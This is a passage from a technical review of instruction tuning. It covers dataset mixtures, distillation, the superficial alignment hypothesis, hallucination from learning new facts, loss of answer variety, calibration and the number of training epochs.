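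The evidence for using some cap is stronger than the evidence for setting it at 4,096. Individual scores varied with no clear trend as the cap changed. On stereotype detection without examples in the prompt, for instance, the model scored 60.2 with a cap of 256, 47.9 with 1,024, 58.9 with 4,096 and 48.2 with 8,192.

Even when each dataset is capped, a collection can dominate the mixture if it contains many datasets. Super-NaturalInstructions, a much larger successor to Natural Instructions, would have supplied 71% of OPT-IML's training examples, compared with 18% from PromptSource (the collection behind T0) and 5% from FLAN. Each collection has its own format, so the model might have overfitted to one format. The team tried nine other sets of proportions and settled on 25% Super-NaturalInstructions, 45% PromptSource and 20% FLAN, with the remaining 10% from four smaller collections.

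This helped some tasks and hurt others. On FLAN tasks from unseen categories, the score with no examples in the prompt rose from 79.2 to 88.8. On new Super-NaturalInstructions tasks from familiar categories, it fell from 69.3 to 63.0. Scores on reasoning tasks with five examples fell from 23.4 to 13.1. Dropping the four small collections gave the worst average, though they made up only a few per cent of the original mixture.

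The team also varied the number of training tasks, using random sets of 16, 64, 256 and 1,024. Training on more tasks improved results on unseen tasks and unseen categories but made no difference on tasks already in training. Adding categories had a less consistent effect. It improved scores when the prompt contained no examples but often lowered them slightly when it contained five.

Small additions of other material had surprisingly large effects:

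- **Pretraining text.** Scores on unseen tasks and categories improved as its share rose to 10% of updates, then declined. The team chose 5%.
- **Worked reasoning.** Datasets with written-out reasoning raised the score on two held-out reasoning tasks from 12.2 to 31.6, measured by overlap with the reference answers. The best overall share was 1%.
- **Dialogue.** A share of only 0.5% lowered the average score without examples from 46.0 to 44.8, because the model became worse at giving answers in the required format. The team left dialogue out.

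The final models trained on about 2 billion tokens. On 14 standard tests, tuning raised the 175-billion-parameter model's average score from 61.4 to 68.2 with no examples in the prompt, but only from 69.9 to 70.3 with 32 examples. FLAN's translation scores had shown a similar pattern.

Iyer and colleagues varied one factor at a time on a single model size, so they could not tell whether the best cap depends on other factors, such as the share of reasoning data. They also acknowledged that they might have made different choices with different task categories.

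### When another source makes the model worse

Under a fixed budget, each new source displaces examples from the others, which is a drawback of including every available dataset, even though OPT-IML's results with more tasks might suggest doing so. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, tested the effects in 751 fine-tuning runs, most of them with 6,000 examples divided equally among the chosen task types. GPT-5-mini generated eight types of task from a single collection of neuroscience papers, so the types differed mainly in what they asked. The training data excluded the task type being tested.

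One unhelpful type of training data could cancel the benefit of the others. An untuned Qwen model with 32 billion parameters correctly answered 20% of multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. After training on all seven other types, it answered 22% correctly. When the researchers dropped three of those types, including critiques of research methods, it answered 34% correctly. Critiques lowered multi-hop accuracy the most at every Qwen size tested and in a Mistral model.

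Similarity between tasks poorly predicted whether training on one would help with another, partly because the benefit was not always mutual. Multi-hop accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher after training on definitions than after training on an average source, but adding multi-hop questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points.

Siboni and Rostami also point out a limit to experiments that measure a mixture only by how many tasks or sources it contains. A rising score shows that the average added source helps, but some sources may still do harm. The same objection applies to OPT-IML's random sets of tasks. Siboni and Rostami's own evidence comes from one narrow subject, and they scored written answers automatically by similarity to a reference, which could mark down a correct answer that was worded differently.

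Neither equal weighting nor size-proportional weighting is consistently better. *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities* (2025) compares them at 25,000 examples. Size-proportional weighting did better on three of six tests, equal weighting did better on two, and they tied on one. Most of the gaps were small.

Developers can also search for the mixture weights automatically. *ADMIRE-BayesOpt* (Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) treats each full training run as one measurement of how good a mixture is. A statistical model predicts the scores of untried mixtures and estimates how uncertain those predictions are, and the program uses both to pick the next run. Much of the search uses small models because they take less computing to train. On data from Tülu 3, an earlier open project from the Allen Institute for AI, this method found the best mixture for a 7-billion-parameter model more than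 five times as fast as a rival method. The average scores plotted for that search all lie between roughly 0.589 and 0.594, so the main benefit was the computing time saved.

### An open mixture and a private one

Olmo 3's instruction data, called Dolci, shows what a large mixture contains in practice. It builds on Tülu 3 and reuses many of its prompts. The team published one mixture for Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and another for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Each has more than two million examples. Calculated from the published counts, the shares are:

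| Type of example | Think (7B) | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 42.2% | 17.4% |
| Code | 29.5% | 15.3% |
| Chat and precise instructions | 19.8% | 20.7% |
| Logic puzzles and other checkable reasoning | – | 21.9% |
| Tool use | – | 10.6% |
| Safety | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Languages other than English | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| FLAN | – | 4.2% |
| Other | 0.2% | 0.2% |

FLAN's instruction tuning in 2021 used only public task datasets, which are now a small part of one mixture. WildChat and OpenAssistant prompts make up 14% of the Instruct examples and 4% of the Think examples.

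To decide what to include, Ettinger and colleagues began with a base set of 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 from one category at a time. In their tests for the Instruct mixture, adding WildChat raised the AlpacaEval score from 5.8 to 19.2. Adding data on precise instructions raised IFEval from 61.7 to 74.1 but lowered a coding score from 23.2 to 14.6. Adding mathematics data raised a mathematics score from 6.6 to 14.2 but lowered IFEval to 54.0. Nearly every category improved at least one score, so the team kept at least part of each. These runs used an older model, OLMo 2, and each addition also increased the total amount of data, so the results are better evidence of which abilities each source affects than of the ideal proportions.

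Some problems in the published data also repeat more often than the number of epochs suggests. About 750,000 of the Think examples come from a mathematics set that pairs each problem with up to 16 different solutions, so the set contains only around 50,000 distinct problems. Over two epochs, the model could train on the same problem 32 times, but on each solution only twice. Varied solutions give it less opportunity to memorise one particular wording.

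Companies tend to disclose much less about commissioned data. According to Meta's report on Llama 3, quoted by Chen and colleagues, Meta repeated some high-quality sources several times in the final mixture and used only part of others. This confirms that a major laboratory gives its sources very different numbers of passes, but the statement does not identify the sources or give the numbers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI was unusually specific and reported how many prompts came from each origin, but it did not release the examples.

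### Adding in-house data without losing general ability

In Flipkart's experiment, Kothari and colleagues trained models that already followed instructions for one more epoch on a mix of 45,000 public examples and 5,000 in-house ones. The in-house examples covered e-commerce tasks such as summarising text and extracting information. The researchers then tested the models on both the company's own tasks and general ones.

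The models learned to match another model's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas in ordinary SFT the only target is the next token of the reference answer. For in-house examples, those probabilities came from an expert model that Flipkart had trained on its e-commerce data. For public examples, they came from a frozen copy of the model made before this stage began, which discouraged the model being trained from drifting away from its earlier behaviour.

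| Model | E-commerce score, out of 10 | MT-Bench, out of 10 | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 8.36 | 7.58 | 90.2% |
| 7B, after | 8.75 | 7.70 | 91.6% |
| 13B, before | 8.40 | 7.70 | 92.7% |
| 13B, after | 8.95 | 7.90 | 93.0% |

MT-Bench has 80 general questions, each with a follow-up. The e-commerce score comes from 2,000 of Flipkart's own questions, and versions of GPT-4 graded all three tests.

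Flipkart did not report a matching run without the in-house data, but the design makes it fairly clear that the e-commerce gain came from the in-house examples and the expert's probabilities for them. The model and its frozen copy were identical at the start, so the model would have learned nothing from the public examples alone. The experiment can't separate the effect of the in-house examples from that of the expert's probabilities. Scores on the general tests rose so little that it is safer to conclude only that general ability did not fall. Flipkart also reported no run with a smaller share of public data, so it is unclear how much was necessary.

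### Learning from other models' answers

Training a model on another model's outputs is called distillation, or imitation when the aim is to copy a competitor's product. In March 2023, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated for less than $500. Later that year, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained a range of models on ChatGPT's answers for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. The models picked up ChatGPT's style much more readily than its knowledge. Human raters judged many of the results competitive with ChatGPT, but the models closed little of the gap on tasks that the imitation data did not cover well.

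Later distillation achieved far more, mainly where the data contained full solutions to hard problems. OpenThinker3, a 7-billion-parameter model, was trained only by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by QwQ-32B, a model with published weights. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, it solved 57.2% of the 2025 AIME competition problems but scored only 51.7 on IFEval and 24.0 on AlpacaEval. Olmo 3 Think was trained on much of the same mathematics data, plus examples of chat and of following precise instructions. After supervised fine-tuning alone, it did about as well on AIME but scored 77.9 on IFEval and 43.9 on AlpacaEval. The two models have different base models, so the data may not explain the whole difference, but the pattern fits the 2023 finding that imitation helps most on the tasks the examples cover.

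Distillation works even better when developers have the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. Kothari and colleagues trained a base model on 20,000 public examples. It averaged 5.77 on MT-Bench after ordinary SFT and 7.24 after learning to match the probabilities and internal attention patterns of Mixtral, a larger open model. This method requires access to the teacher's internals, which companies with closed models do not give outsiders.

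Training a model to imitate another model's outputs can also stop helping. When Ettinger and colleagues trained their finished SFT model further on reasoning from Qwen3 32B, its performance got worse. The same reasoning helped when they paired it with weaker answers and trained the model to prefer the better answer in each pair.

Using a closed model's answers also raises a question of permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, though training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, is common and not in itself illegal (Reuters investigation in AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, 2026). On 8 September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. Anthropic separately attributed campaigns against its Claude models to seven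 Chinese laboratories, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that these disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI accused the Chinese laboratory Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

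### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders cannot search a private training mixture for test questions, so they have to trust the developer's own check, if there was one. This matters particularly for claims about performance on unseen tasks. Ettinger and colleagues removed training examples that shared at least half of a test question's eight-word sequences, and anyone can repeat that search on the published data.

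Outsiders also cannot work out how many passes the model made over each source, because they would need to know every dataset's size and its share of the sampled examples. If a company reports two epochs and no sign of overfitting, the model may still have seen a small commissioned dataset in the mixture twenty times. When a model trained with private data beats one trained on public data, the cause could be better answers, more answers, different mixture weights or a closer match to the test. A closer match partly explained InstructGPT's advantage.

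The origin of the answers is equally hard to establish. A company may call its data proprietary even if another company's model generated most of it, and readers who can't see the data have little way of telling.

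## What does instruction tuning change in a model's behaviour?

Instruction-tuning datasets are tiny compared with the pretraining text, so many researchers think this stage mostly teaches a model how to answer and adds little to what it knows. The evidence supports that view fairly well for style and facts, but less well for mathematics and other reasoning, where scores keep rising with more data. Tuned models may also invent more facts, vary their answers less and indicate less reliably how likely they are to be right. Reinforcement learning causes some of these changes too, so comparing a base model with a finished assistant often can't show which stage was responsible.

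### The superficial alignment hypothesis and LIMA

Zhou and colleagues named this view the superficial alignment hypothesis in the LIMA paper. Under this hypothesis, a model gains nearly all its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining. Alignment, which here means SFT and any later training on human preferences, then teaches the model which format to use with people, out of the many it has already learned. If tuning only steers the model towards a kind of text it can already write, a small set of good examples should be enough.

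The team put together 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in all:

| Source | Examples | Average answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Stories from Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
| Written by the team | 200 | 334 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 92 |

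"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" aimed for varied prompts but answers in one consistent style. It took highly rated answers from Stack Exchange and dropped any that were very short, very long or in the first person. The answers written for the paper often acknowledged the question before answering it. Thirteen of the prompts written for the paper were harmful or offensive requests, which the answers partly or fully refused.

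LIMA is a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters, trained on these examples for 15 epochs without reinforcement learning, using dropout that increased towards the top layers. Validation perplexity (the exponential of the validation loss) got worse during training while the model's answers got better. The team therefore chose a checkpoint by hand between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 development prompts.

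The test set had 230 prompts written by other members of the team and 70 from Reddit. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of leading models from April 2023, and rated LIMA's answer as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been trained with reinforcement learning. These figures include ties, so people preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

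The researchers then graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They judged 25 excellent and 19 acceptable, and failed six. They also tested the model on 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, such as a request for a stand-up routine. Nine answers were excellent, seven were acceptable and four failed. This is encouraging, but 20 prompts are too few to detect a moderate drop in quality. The paper also acknowledges that the people who wrote the test prompts had been in close contact with those who wrote the training prompts.

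Further experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model, with ChatGPT grading the answers from 1 to 6. Models trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples scored higher than those trained on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions, and half a point higher than those trained on 2,000 unfiltered Stack Exchange examples. Using up to 16 times as much filtered data made no clear difference. The wikiHow comparison is weak evidence that varied prompts help, because the two sites differ in other ways. The filtered and unfiltered examples both came from Stack Exchange, so comparing them isolates the effect of quality better.

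The model was weak at conversation at first, since none of its 1,000 training examples had more than one turn. Adding 30 dialogues raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1% and cut failures from 15 in 42 replies to one in 46. Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that the model already had the ability, since 30 examples could hardly have taught it to converse from nothing.

LIMA's results fit the hypothesis but are only indirect evidence for it. They show that people liked the answers, but give little information about what had changed inside the model or whether it could solve harder problems.

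### Which tokens change

A more direct test compares a tuned model with its base model one token at a time. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the tuned model write an answer, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far and checked how it ranked the tuned model's next token. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

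Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the tokens written by the chat version of Llama 2 were also the base model's top prediction, and 92.2% were among its top three. The tokens outside the top three mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and the openings of apologies. In one answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and most of the details of its size matched the base model's top predictions.

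Meta trained Llama 2's chat version with both SFT and reinforcement learning, so this pair alone can't separate the effects of the two methods. But Lin and colleagues also tested Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which were trained with SFT only. Shifted tokens made up roughly 5% to 8% of the text in all three cases, and many were the same words, so SFT alone can produce the pattern.

In this test, the base model was given the tuned model's answer up to each position, which helped it considerably. Once a text begins "Thank you for asking! The", an answer is the obvious continuation. Without that text, the base model might never have started an answer. Consistent with this, the differences between the models were largest in the first few tokens and shrank after that.

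A small share of changed tokens can also matter a great deal. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet the other 5% could be very hard to find. *Nudging* (2024) adds that base and tuned models disagree more often where the base model is uncertain, so tuning often decides between tokens where the base model did not strongly favour any one of them.

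To support their measurements, Lin and colleagues gave base models a fixed prompt containing general directions and three sample answers in an assistant's style. On the researchers' own set of 1,000 varied requests, the prompted base models matched or beat Mistral-Instruct and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The prompt changed no weights, so the base models must already have had what they needed to give those answers.

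Training on reasoning can change more than style. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same method to models trained on mathematics and reasoning, and compared SFT with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to a question against one another. GRPO shifted far fewer tokens than SFT, and the ones it did shift were closely tied to calculation and keeping track of constraints.

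### Learning from answers without instructions

To test how much of instruction tuning is necessary, Hewitt and colleagues removed the instructions from LIMA's data and trained 7-billion-parameter models on the answers alone, so nothing in training linked a request to its answer. The resulting Llama 2 model won 43.3% of AlpacaEval comparisons with a model tuned on the full data, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model won 2.4%. With OLMo, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, the answer-only version won 43.7% and the base model 4.7%. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) also trained models on answers alone and found that they could use instructions.

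Another of Hewitt's experiments suggests why this works. The researchers gave each model an instruction and compared the probability it assigned to that instruction's real answer with the probability it assigned to a good answer to a different instruction. The base Llama 2 model gave the real answer the higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the tuned model 77.4%. The base model could therefore already match answers to instructions at least as well as the tuned one. But it gave an even higher probability to continuations that weren't answers, so it wrote those instead.

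Training on a single narrow task can be enough to make a model answer general requests. Hewitt and colleagues trained Llama 2 on one such task at a time and then tested it on general requests. After training on mathematics problems, it won 23.7% of comparisons with the normally tuned model, and after training on poems, it won 22.9%. The model trained on poems wrote ordinary prose when asked how US states got their names. The exception was a model trained on chess games, which answered nearly everything with chess moves and won 2.1%.

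The team even got a win rate of 24.4% from Llama 2 without further training, by adjusting its predictions with three handwritten rules. The rules made the model more likely to stop as the answer grew longer, penalised repeated words and changed the probabilities of 15 particular words throughout. A win rate of 24% is far from parity, and many of these answers were poor. The experiments show how easily a base model can be made to answer requests, though not necessarily well.

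Pretraining data may already contain instructions and answers, in which case some instruction tuning has happened before the experiment starts. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama 2. But they got much the same results with OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included any such data.

### Skills that keep improving with more data

Most of this evidence comes from general requests, for which a fluent and well-organised answer goes a long way. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, looked instead at tasks with more objective scores, including school mathematics, coding and multi-hop questions. They trained Llama and Mistral base models for three epochs on up to 10,000 examples of one skill at a time. The score $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

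$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

Here $b$ is a constant fitted for each model and task. Under this rule, every tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by the same factor. The rule can hold only over a limited range, since no score can exceed 100%, but the models showed no sign of the levelling off after the first thousand examples that LIMA's results might suggest.

The team then used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, much as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew, and they accounted for most of the change in total errors.

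They also trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA's data and compared it with the same model trained on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. GPT-4o nevertheless preferred the LIMA version's answers in 84.4% of comparisons and the mathematics version's in only 0.24%. On multi-hop questions, GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model. Preference ratings can therefore fail to reflect a large gap in ability, which weakens LIMA's results as evidence about anything beyond general chat.

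Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. But scores could rise either because a model has gained a new ability or because it uses an old one more reliably. Results for Olmo 3 favour the second explanation, at least for easy mathematics. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report that the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 56% of GSM8K problems with a single attempt at each, and at least 94% with 16 attempts. After SFT, the Think version solved 92% with a single attempt, nearly as many as the base model solved with 16.

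School mathematics is fairly easy, though. Olmo 3 Think's supervised stage used over two million examples, many of them long worked solutions, and the model solved more than half of the 2025 AIME competition problems after that stage alone. That much training seems to teach more than format, even if every step in the solutions resembles something in the pretraining text.

Reinforcement learning can make up for much of what SFT leaves out. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) inserted realistic errors into GSM8K solutions and trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on them. With SFT alone, average accuracy fell from 43.6% with correct solutions to 13.8% when every example contained an error. After GRPO, accuracy reached about 60% regardless of how many solutions had been wrong. In these scores, a problem counts as solved if either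 of two attempts is correct.

In the most striking run, SFT used only eight three-line additions, all with wrong answers. These taught the model where to put its working and its result, but nothing useful about arithmetic. After GRPO, the model reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% for one first trained on full, correct solutions and 35.0% for one with no SFT. Eight additions with correct answers led to only 60.9%, so results from so few examples may vary a good deal. However, nearly all the larger sets of additions also led to higher scores than the full solutions.

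For this small model, SFT needed to supply only the format if reinforcement learning followed, but the content of the solutions made a large difference when SFT was the last stage. The superficial alignment hypothesis doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### Which versions of the hypothesis survive

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording, since "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" have no agreed meaning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with something measurable. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score, when the program can use the model's weights for free:

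$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

$T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, $\theta$ the model's weights and $P_\theta$ a program with access to them. The program must contain any prompt, training data or new weights it uses. The hypothesis is then that, for many difficult tasks, access to a pretrained model lets a short program reach a high score.

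Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the team looked for short ones that worked. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of 545 plain characters, raised Olmo 3 32B's score on GSM8K to 72.2%. None of the pretrained models they tested had scored above 29.6% without adaptation. Another program of similar length raised Olmo 3 7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU. The shortest useful programs mostly contained compressed prompts, so they didn't change the model's weights.

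This version of the hypothesis is compatible with Raghavendra's results, because a high score may take little data to reach while a still higher one takes much more. It is also weaker than the original, because it allows later training to improve a model's best score. That happened with SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. The highest GSM8K score the team could get from it rose from 58.4% after pretraining to 82.8% after all later training. Some of that gain may reflect the GSM8K training problems in the later data.

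As originally claimed, a base model needs very few examples to take on an assistant's style. But a small dataset is not always sufficient, as it fails for mathematics, coding and multi-hop questions. Whether SFT creates new capabilities is still unsettled, and the answer partly depends on whether solving a problem once in 16 attempts counts as being able to solve it.

### New facts make a model less reliable on old ones

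If facts come mainly from pretraining, tuning a model on unfamiliar ones might teach it to make things up, because it has to reproduce answers it could not have given on its own. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using short factual questions and PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google.

They first tested which questions the model could already answer, asking each one with ten different sets of worked examples. Each time, they took the model's most probable answer and also sampled others at random. They labelled a fact "unknown" if the model never produced the correct answer, and "highly known" if its most probable answer was correct every time. Of the two categories in between, "maybe known" covered facts for which the most probable answer was sometimes correct.

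The team then trained the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions about other facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on the development set peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown facts did almost no harm, and removing them barely changed the results. By 50 epochs the model had learned everything in the training set, and the damage was clear:

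| Facts in the training set | All test questions, best epoch | All test questions, 50 epochs | Highly known facts, best epoch | Highly known facts, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the highly known test questions wrong, though the base model had answered them correctly every time. Fifty epochs on highly known facts did almost no damage, so training for many epochs was harmful mainly when the facts were unknown.

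The researchers also fitted a simple equation to the accuracy after each epoch:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. For a model that has learned its whole training set, the equation gives 44.2% if all the facts are known and 36.4% if half are unknown.

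In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in newer models. They trained Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall when they left the unknown facts out of training.

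Their next experiments point to interference between similar facts as a main cause. The team made up facts about invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes. The realistic names caused forgetting that grew sharply with the number of facts, while a million facts about codes caused almost none. After learning that "Bergadena" is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. These results count against two other explanations. If SFT only taught a model to guess, any unfamiliar fact should do harm, and if the model were running out of capacity, the number of new facts should matter most.

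Kaplan and colleagues also found that learning the task format and learning new facts depend on different parts of the network. When they trained only the attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, the model learned to answer in the right form but learned only 1% of the new facts. It kept 93% accuracy on the known facts outside the training set. Training only the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, led to almost the same learning and forgetting as training the whole network.

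Ordinary instruction data contains fewer new facts and does less damage. After training on 15,000 Alpaca examples, the model's accuracy on held-out facts was only 2.6 points lower than before this training, though it was 7.4 points below the best level in any of the runs.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) studied longer answers, using about 3,500 OpenAssistant conversations. They split each training answer into separate claims and asked the base model, Qwen 3 4B, several questions about each claim to test whether the model knew it. The model could recall 79.4% of the claims that depended on knowledge. The team then trained versions of the model on answers with different shares of known claims and checked each version's biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 51.8% of the checked claims after training on only known claims, 39.5% after training on an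 even mix, and 39.1% after training on only unknown claims.

Much of this improvement came from refusing to answer. The model trained on known claims declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies, compared with 13 for the model trained on the even mix, and it wrote fewer correct claims in total. Finding no difference between half and none also fits poorly with the linear relationship that Gekhman and colleagues found, though the two studies measured quite different things.

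The later stages of training had a similar effect on the published versions of Olmo 3 Instruct. The share of supported claims in its biographies rose from 30.7% after SFT to 45.7% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and to 51.8% after reinforcement learning. Refusals rose from 9 to 200 and then 229. On a wider range of subjects, where the model refused far less often, the share barely changed. These later stages can reduce invented facts, but here they mainly taught the model when not to answer.

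### Less varied answers

Tuned models tend to give much the same answer each time. To find out which stage is responsible, Karouzos and colleagues followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety:

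| Model | SFT | Training on pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused the largest loss of variety in both full pipelines. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to the data, because two related models had written Think's training answers while Instruct's came from more sources. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, since Instruct was trained from the version of Think produced by SFT and then regained some of the lost variety.

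Models trained with reinforcement learning alone kept most of the variety in their answers, but they solved only 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems, against 93% for the finished Think model. But in Instruct's training, the reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning reduced variety even on questions where the model had found no correct answer to converge on.

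Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, less than 10% of the narrowing remained on one coding test, about 60% on mathematics and 83% on IFEval. The trade-off between variety and quality was clearest in creative writing. The base model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, and the tuned models' stories to about 2.6. Yet a language model judged the tuned models' stories better in over 97% of comparisons.

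The loss of diversity also makes repeated attempts less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's GSM8K score by 24%. It improved the Think model's score by only 0.4%, because that model's answers were nearly all the same.

### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure this by sorting answers into groups by confidence and calculating the expected calibration error:

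$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b)\big|$$

$B_b$ is one group, $N$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence. A model that is right 74% of the time but 90% confident in every answer has an error of 0.16.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback worsen calibration even when accuracy improves. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a 2023 analysis by Zhu and others that attributed the problem mainly to instruction tuning and synthetic data. The paper also reports that tuned models are too confident when they assess their own answers.

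*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) seems to contradict this. Xie, Liu and Yao trained Qwen3-4B further on the same data with different methods. SFT reduced its calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, whereas GRPO and training on preference pairs made its confidence less reliable.

They explain this by what each training method optimises. If "yes" is correct for 70% of the questions of some kind, and the model can't distinguish those questions from the rest, the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, which is also the calibrated value. A reward for correct answers is highest when the model always says "yes", so reinforcement learning pushes the probability towards 1.

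Ordinary instruction tuning may not improve calibration as it did for Xie and colleagues. They trained on examples of the same seven tasks they tested, including examples in which the model judged its own answers, and they started from a model that reinforcement learning had already made overconfident. The questions in a typical instruction set differ from those users later ask, and its answers sound equally sure whether or not the model could have known them. Repeated passes also push the probabilities of the training answers towards 1, which may worsen calibration.

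The effect of reinforcement learning on a model's confidence depends on the reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on three small models. Rewarding only correct answers produced the most overconfidence. Rewards that included the Brier score, the squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the result, produced well-calibrated models.

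Even with a suitable reward, reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models almost always state one of a few high confidence values, and that this persists through reinforcement learning because the models rarely produce lower ones. Adding a supervised fine-tuning stage beforehand, with a wider range of calibrated confidence values, reduced calibration error with all five reinforcement learning methods they tested, while accuracy stayed about the same.

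## How many epochs help, and what do extra ones cost?

The useful number of epochs depends on what a developer measures. Validation loss is often lowest after one or two epochs, while accuracy and judged quality can hold steady or improve for many more. InstructGPT was trained for 16 epochs and LIMA for 15, both well past the point of lowest validation loss. Two studies from 2026 seem to give opposite recommendations, one for 16 or more epochs on a small set of long reasoning examples and the other for stopping after about two. Extra epochs can make answers less varied, weaken a model's general ability to follow instructions and make private training text easier to extract.

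### How answers can improve while validation loss gets worse

Validation loss depends on the probability a model gives to one particular answer, but most requests have many good answers. Suppose the reference answer to a question about a coffee stain begins with "Dab", and "Blot" would also begin a good answer. After one epoch, a model gives "Dab" a probability of 0.30, "Blot" 0.40, and openings that lead to poor answers 0.30. After eight epochs, it gives "Dab" 0.02, "Blot" 0.95 and the poor openings 0.03, so the loss on "Dab" rises even though a poor opening has become less likely.

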